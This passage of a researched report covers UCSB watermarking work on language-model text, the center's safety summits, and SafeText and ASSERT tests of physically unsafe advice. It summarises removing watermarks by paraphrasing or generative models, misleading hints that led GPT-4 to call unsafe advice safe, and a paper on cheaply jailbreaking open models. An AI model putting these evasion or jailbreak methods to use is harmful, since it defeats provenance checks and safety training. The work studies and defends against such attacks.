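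The software shuffles the vocabulary, then goes through the tokens in that order, flipping a biased coin for each until it accepts one, which it adds to the text. It accepts token v with probability e^((u(v) − u*)/T), where u(v) is the token's score, u* is the highest score of any token, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The top-scoring token is always accepted if the software reaches it, so the search never goes past it.

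In the example, "dog" is a quarter as likely as "cat". It is chosen only if it comes first in the shuffle, which happens half the time, and then passes a coin flip weighted to succeed one time in four. So "dog" appears 12.5% of the time, compared with 20% under ordinary sampling. Permute-and-Flip chooses the most likely word more often than ordinary sampling does.

An equivalent way to describe this procedure is to pick the token with the largest value of u(v)/T − ln r(v), where r(v) is a random number between 0 and 1. The watermark replaces r(v) with a keyed pseudorandom number, as Aaronson's does. Low numbers now help a token win. "Dog" beats "cat" only if its number is less than a quarter of the number for "cat", which again happens 12.5% of the time. The detector adds up −ln r over the text and checks whether the total is unusually high.

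Part of the claim about Permute-and-Flip's quality is a theorem. At the same temperature, the tokens it picks score at least as high on average as those picked by ordinary sampling, and in some cases they fall only half as far short of the best possible score. Both methods have the same stability guarantee, which limits how much small errors in the scores can shift the probabilities.

They also ran experiments in which Llama-2-7B continued web pages and its chat version followed instructions. For the green-list scheme, they used Kirchenbauer's version, whose list depended on the previous eight tokens, and left out their own fixed list. Detection rates are again measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

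| Scheme | Perplexity, web pages | Detected, web pages | Perplexity, instructions | Detected, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no watermark | 12.47 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 16.62 | 99.1% | 2.20 | 59.6% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 11.41 | 98.8% | 1.70 | 85.8% |
| Permute-and-Flip | 8.33 | 98.4% | 1.69 | 81.0% |

On web pages, Permute-and-Flip had clearly lower perplexity than Aaronson's scheme and almost the same detection rate. When the model followed instructions, which is closer to how people use chatbots, Permute-and-Flip's perplexity was only slightly lower and its detection rate was nearly five points worse.

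Even the result on web pages is less impressive than it looks, because lowering the temperature also reduces perplexity. At T = 0.8 instead of 1, Aaronson's scheme reached a perplexity of 4.03 and still detected 98.2% of the texts. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good writing. Always choosing the top token gave the lowest perplexity, 1.14, but the text was constantly repetitive. A fairer test compares detection at equal quality. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the researchers calculated that Permute-and-Flip is never worse than Aaronson's scheme by this test and is sometimes slightly better. Overall, the method seems to be a small improvement with a neat proof behind it.

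Permute-and-Flip was no more resistant to paraphrasing than Aaronson's watermark. When DIPPER paraphrased the texts at its milder setting, the detector identified 37.4% of those with the Permute-and-Flip watermark and 36.7% of those with Aaronson's. Permute-and-Flip did work well on short texts, with 92% detected when they were cut to 30 tokens but otherwise unaltered.

The group also worked on images. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that invisible watermarks can generally be removed.

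### Yu-Xiang Wang's work since 2025, and watermarks in use

Most of the group's research on text watermarks dates from before 2025. Yu-Xiang Wang and Li helped write *SoK* (2024), a broad survey which describes watermarking as a promising way to tell human and AI work apart. In December 2024, they and Zhao taught a tutorial on watermarking language models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Permute-and-Flip* appeared at ICLR, another such conference, in 2025.

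Yu-Xiang Wang taught a course on the safety of generative AI at UC San Diego in fall 2025, and in early 2026 he still listed watermarking among his recent interests. He also co-wrote a NeurIPS 2025 report with Li, Zhao and 16 others on a contest to stress-test image watermarks. But the news on his homepage, which runs to January 2026, includes no new method for watermarking text. The two papers he announced that month were about making language models run faster and about the theory of deep learning.

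Companies now use text watermarks widely. In October 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that deployment "remains limited". Their co-author Yuheng Bu later helped organize the center's 2026 summit. A year after *Position*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, reported in *TextSeal2* that Google watermarks text from Gemini, Anthropic marks Claude's outputs and OpenAI uses a scheme called textGrain. Meta has released its own scheme, TextSeal. *TextSeal2* also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

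These newer schemes resemble Aaronson's more than the green list. TextSeal builds directly on his method, while Google's and OpenAI's schemes tie the choice of token to a secret key in other ways, without changing the model's average probabilities. Sander and colleagues avoid green lists because such lists trade quality for easier detection. Much of the recent work deals with practical problems that the UCSB papers mostly did not address, such as giving varied answers to the same prompt and working with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them to save time.

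Sander and colleagues tested their new version, TextSeal2, on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, allowing one false alarm per thousand texts. It detected 91% of the answers, and 89% with speculative decoding. Speculative decoding reduced detection from 89% to 50% for Google's scheme and from 89% to 67% for OpenAI's, or to 84% with OpenAI's own recipe, which was somewhat slower. Meta was testing its own product against its rivals, so the ranking deserves some caution.

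A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is ten times stricter than the standard in most of the UCSB experiments, but it may still be too lax. Phan and colleagues imagine a platform that scans a million documents, of which 1,000 are watermarked. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 999 false ones. At the 1% rate that Zhao and colleagues often used, it would produce 9,990 false flags, and only about one in twelve flagged documents would be watermarked.

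## How does the center present safety and watermarking research?

The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning covers safety and watermarking at its events, but neither subject appears in its mission statement. Safety was the subject of a keynote in 2021, safety and watermarking took up much of the 2023 summit, and one talk in 2026 was about watermarking.

### Stuart Russell's keynote in 2021

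Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, opened the October 2021 summit with a keynote called "Human Compatible AI", in a session chaired by William Wang. The title echoes Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, in which he argues that the usual way of building AI is dangerous because engineers give a machine a fixed goal, and a very capable machine will pursue that goal even if the goal leaves out something people care about. For example, a machine whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly might experiment on people without their consent.

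Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Learning preferences from behavior is hard because people often act inconsistently or by mistake.

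This was an unusual subject for the center at the time, and most of the day was about AI for social good. The talk on the program closest to Russell's was probably one on trust and societal values by David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at UC San Diego.

### The October 2023 summit

Two years later, the center gave these subjects a much larger part of its summit on generative AI, which co-director Yu-Xiang Wang and director William Wang opened. One announced topic was "The Human Alignment Problem", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The center listed eight research talks.

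| Speaker | Subject | Session chair |
|---|---|---|
| Tatsu Hashimoto, Stanford | Language models as simulators in research on following instructions | Shiyu Chang |
| Scott Aaronson, UT Austin | Watermarking language models | Yu-Xiang Wang |
| Yao Qin, UCSB | Robustness when new data differ from the training data | William Wang |
| Xuandong Zhao, UCSB | AI attacks against invisible watermarks | William Wang |
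| Eric Wong, University of Pennsylvania | Adversarial attacks on language models | Yao Qin |
| Yan Liu, University of Southern California | Understanding neural networks through feature interactions | Xifeng Yan |
| Haewon Jeong, UCSB | Fair predictions from flawed data | Xifeng Yan |
| Tevfik Bultan, UCSB | Software engineering in the age of AI | Xifeng Yan |

Aaronson, Zhao and Wong all spoke about misuse of AI or defenses against it. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model fail. Wong had just co-written two papers on jailbreaks, one presenting an automated attack and the other a defense, so his talk probably drew on them.

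The program covered some of the announced topics better than others. None of the eight titles mentioned copyright or alignment. Watermarking is relevant to attribution because it can show which company's model produced a text, and Hashimoto's work on following instructions is close to alignment. Copyright or alignment may also have come up in the closing panel on responsible AI, which included Aaronson, Hashimoto, Liu and Wong. The moderator, Giovanni Vigna, directs ACTION, an institute for AI in cybersecurity that co-sponsored the summit.

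### Why treat watermarking as safety research?

Aaronson himself classified watermarking as safety research. In spring 2023, he gave a public lecture in Austin titled "AI Safety". The abstract, in the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023), lists his watermarking scheme first among the work he planned to discuss. He had developed the scheme during a year's leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety and theoretical computer science.

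Yu-Xiang Wang's talk slides, *On Watermarking Generative AI in Generative AI Era*, give a similar reason. People can use language models to produce fake news, frauds and scams, so it would help to know which texts a machine wrote. This is a more modest kind of safety than Russell's, because a watermark only helps people find out afterward where a text came from and doesn't improve the model's goals. Even that works only if the person misusing AI chose a model that adds watermarks.

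Watermarking also had a commercial purpose. In *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, Zhao, Yu-Xiang Wang and Li (2023) proposed a method to help companies prove that a rival had trained a cheap copy of their model on its outputs. They argued that this would also help the public, because if copying is easy, owners will raise their prices far above the cost of the service, and researchers and public-interest projects won't be able to pay. That is possible, but the direct benefit goes to the owner. When the copier tried to remove the watermark, their method identified copied models better than earlier methods did, by 19 to 29 points on a standard 100-point measure of ranking accuracy.

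The work also relates to fairness, which brings it closer to the center's stated mission. In their paper on the fixed green list, Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays scored well below the detection threshold, so the detector avoided the false alarms that other AI detectors had raised.

Zhao's talk at the summit was about the weakness of watermarks. He had worked on a paper that tested four invisible image watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures. Zhao and his colleagues used generative models to remove three of the watermarks more than 99% of the time, generally without much damage to the pictures. The fourth was much harder to remove, but adding it had noticeably blurred the images. They recommended moving away from invisible watermarks toward alternatives such as semantic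 ones, which change what a picture shows instead of hiding a signal in its pixels.

The organizers deserve credit for scheduling this talk about an hour after Aaronson's. Anyone who stayed for both heard how to watermark AI output and how watermarks can fail, although Aaronson spoke about text and Zhao's paper was about images.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) still cites the finding about images, along with a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, as evidence that a determined attacker can weaken invisible watermarks. It adds that the watermarks generally survive ordinary editing, such as compressing a file or converting it to another format. They are therefore more useful for labeling pictures that nobody is trying to disguise than for catching a careful forger.

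### Watermarking under a new director

Watermarking returned to the program in January 2026, after Xin (Eric) Wang had become director. Yuheng Bu gave a talk called "Beyond the Algorithm: Watermarking for AI". The UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning listed it as one of six short talks by UCSB faculty. The other five were about agents, restoring sight, robotics, attention in the brain, and spatial interaction between people and AI.

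Watermarking remained a topic after Yu-Xiang Wang moved to San Diego, but a much smaller one than in 2023. UC Santa Barbara didn't mention it when advertising the summit. The simplest explanation for Bu's talk is that he works on watermarking and was helping to run the event. His work with Zhao on *Position* also links him to the earlier group.

### Safety tests by William Wang and his students

William Wang's students worked on physical safety, the subject of the GPT-3 test in Mei's lecture. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) introduced that test, which uses advice that sounds harmless unless the reader knows why it is dangerous.

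They built it in five steps:

1. They collected about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums that give deliberately bad advice as a joke.
2. Five paid workers judged whether each post could lead to physical harm. The researchers kept a post if at least four agreed, which left 2,147.
3. Another five workers judged whether a child would have the common sense to ignore the advice. The researchers kept a post if at least three said no, which left 370.
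4. The researchers split each post into a situation and a piece of advice, giving 367 different situations.
5. Workers wrote three pieces of safe advice for each situation, or about 1,100 in all.

The researchers first had three models complete each situation three times. Human judges found that 0.5% of the completions from GPT-3 could cause physical harm, compared with 1.5% from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The third model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on everyday knowledge, had the highest rate, at 7%. This may be because it gave concrete instructions more often, while the other two often wrote something too vague to follow, such as telling people with headaches that they were not alone.

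They then asked GPT-3 whether each piece of advice could cause harm. It correctly labeled 88.8% of the safe advice, but it also labeled 24% of the unsafe advice as safe, including the suggestion to spray WD-40, a lubricant, on squeaking brake discs. Its overall accuracy of 85.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called everything safe would have scored 75%.

*Foveate, Attribute, and Rationalize* (2022), by Mei, Levy and William Wang, tried to improve on this. Their system had a model work out what information it needed, look that up online, and then judge the advice and explain its answer. Overall accuracy rose to 91.4%, and one version recognized 95.9% of the unsafe advice. But they used a newer version of GPT-3 than the original test had and gave it worked examples, so the online search can't explain all of the improvement.

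In *ASSERT*, Mei, Levy and William Wang (2023) then tested how easily a model changes its answer. They automatically generated new questions from *SafeText* by rewording the old ones, inventing related situations, and adding misleading hints. They got the hints by asking a model for possible benefits of an unsafe action. One hint was that leaving bacon on the counter for 48 hours would concentrate its flavor, and GPT-4 then called this safe.

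Rewording made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4, but the accuracy of Vicuna, a smaller open model, fell by about seven points on unsafe advice. The related situations were a weaker test. Workers rated how harmful each one was, and the researchers discarded more than half of the 8,315 generated situations because their ratings were too low. This made the labels more reliable but probably removed the hardest cases, and three of the four models scored higher on the new questions than on the originals.

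The misleading hints increased errors the most. The table shows how often each model classified unsafe advice as safe. The first column is the paper's final error rates minus the increases it reports.

| Model | No hint | One misleading hint | Hint plus four misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 6% | 13.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 | about 2.5% | 19.8% | 33.1% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on questions without a misleading hint, but a single hint misled it more often than it misled GPT-3.5. Part of the increase from the first column may come from losing the worked examples, though. The questions without a hint seem to have come with four worked examples that weren't misleading, while the questions with one hint came with none.

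The first column also raises doubt about how much the online searches helped. *ASSERT* used the same version of GPT-3.5 as the search system. With four worked examples and no searching, that model classified 94% of the unsafe advice correctly. Most of the search system's improvement on unsafe advice may therefore have come from the newer model and the examples.

GPT-3's error rate was 24%, and a year later GPT-4's was about 2.5%, so the original test quickly became easy, even allowing for the worked examples. None of these figures describes today's chatbots. The more lasting lesson is probably that a model can do well on plain questions and still answer wrongly when the person asking supplies a bad reason.

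In one fairness study Mei described in the same lecture, researchers gave GPT-2 the openings of the same texts in African American English and standard American English. They then compared the tone of its continuations, since a consistent difference could reinforce stereotypes.

### Is this the center's research?

The papers do not credit the center. Levy and colleagues listed UCSB, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania as their affiliations, and thanked two Amazon programs, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Robert N. Noyce Trust, a charitable foundation. The paper on online searches acknowledges the trust and the same NSF grant. In *ASSERT*, Mei and colleagues named no funder, but thanked Xifeng Yan, a UCSB computer scientist, for ideas. The watermarking paper on copied models lists the computer science department as its authors' affiliation, and acknowledges the NSF and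 a UCSB fellowship.

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that attackers needed little computation to defeat safety training in open models, which anyone can download and run. The group included both William Wang and Yu-Xiang Wang. They too listed their universities and one company laboratory, but not the center.

This is fairly good evidence that the center did not pay for most of the work directly, because researchers normally thank their funders. It is weaker evidence about indirect support. Levy and colleagues thanked Alexa Knowledge, among other Amazon programs, and Amazon Science described a company gift to the center in the period when Levy held an Amazon fellowship. The students may have thanked Amazon for some money that came through the center.

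One reasonable view is that the center gave these researchers a shared home and influenced what they chose to study. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia, a co-author of *SafeText*, also gave one of the center's distinguished lectures. UCSB political scientist Bruce Bimber co-wrote a related paper in Mei's slides, about defining and reducing covertly unsafe text, which is the kind of collaboration across fields that the university said it wanted from the center. The jailbreaking paper, which both directors co-wrote, appeared three months after a summit where William Wang chaired Zhao's talk and Wong spoke about attacks on language models.

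The other view is that the center put a common label on work that separate laboratories were already doing. The dates mostly support this view. *SafeText* came out a year before the 2023 summit, and the papers on the green list and on removing image watermarks came out four months before it, so the summit showcased existing research. The jailbreaking paper is the most likely exception, but both Wangs had been professors in the same department for five years and Zhao was a student there, so they hardly needed a center to meet.
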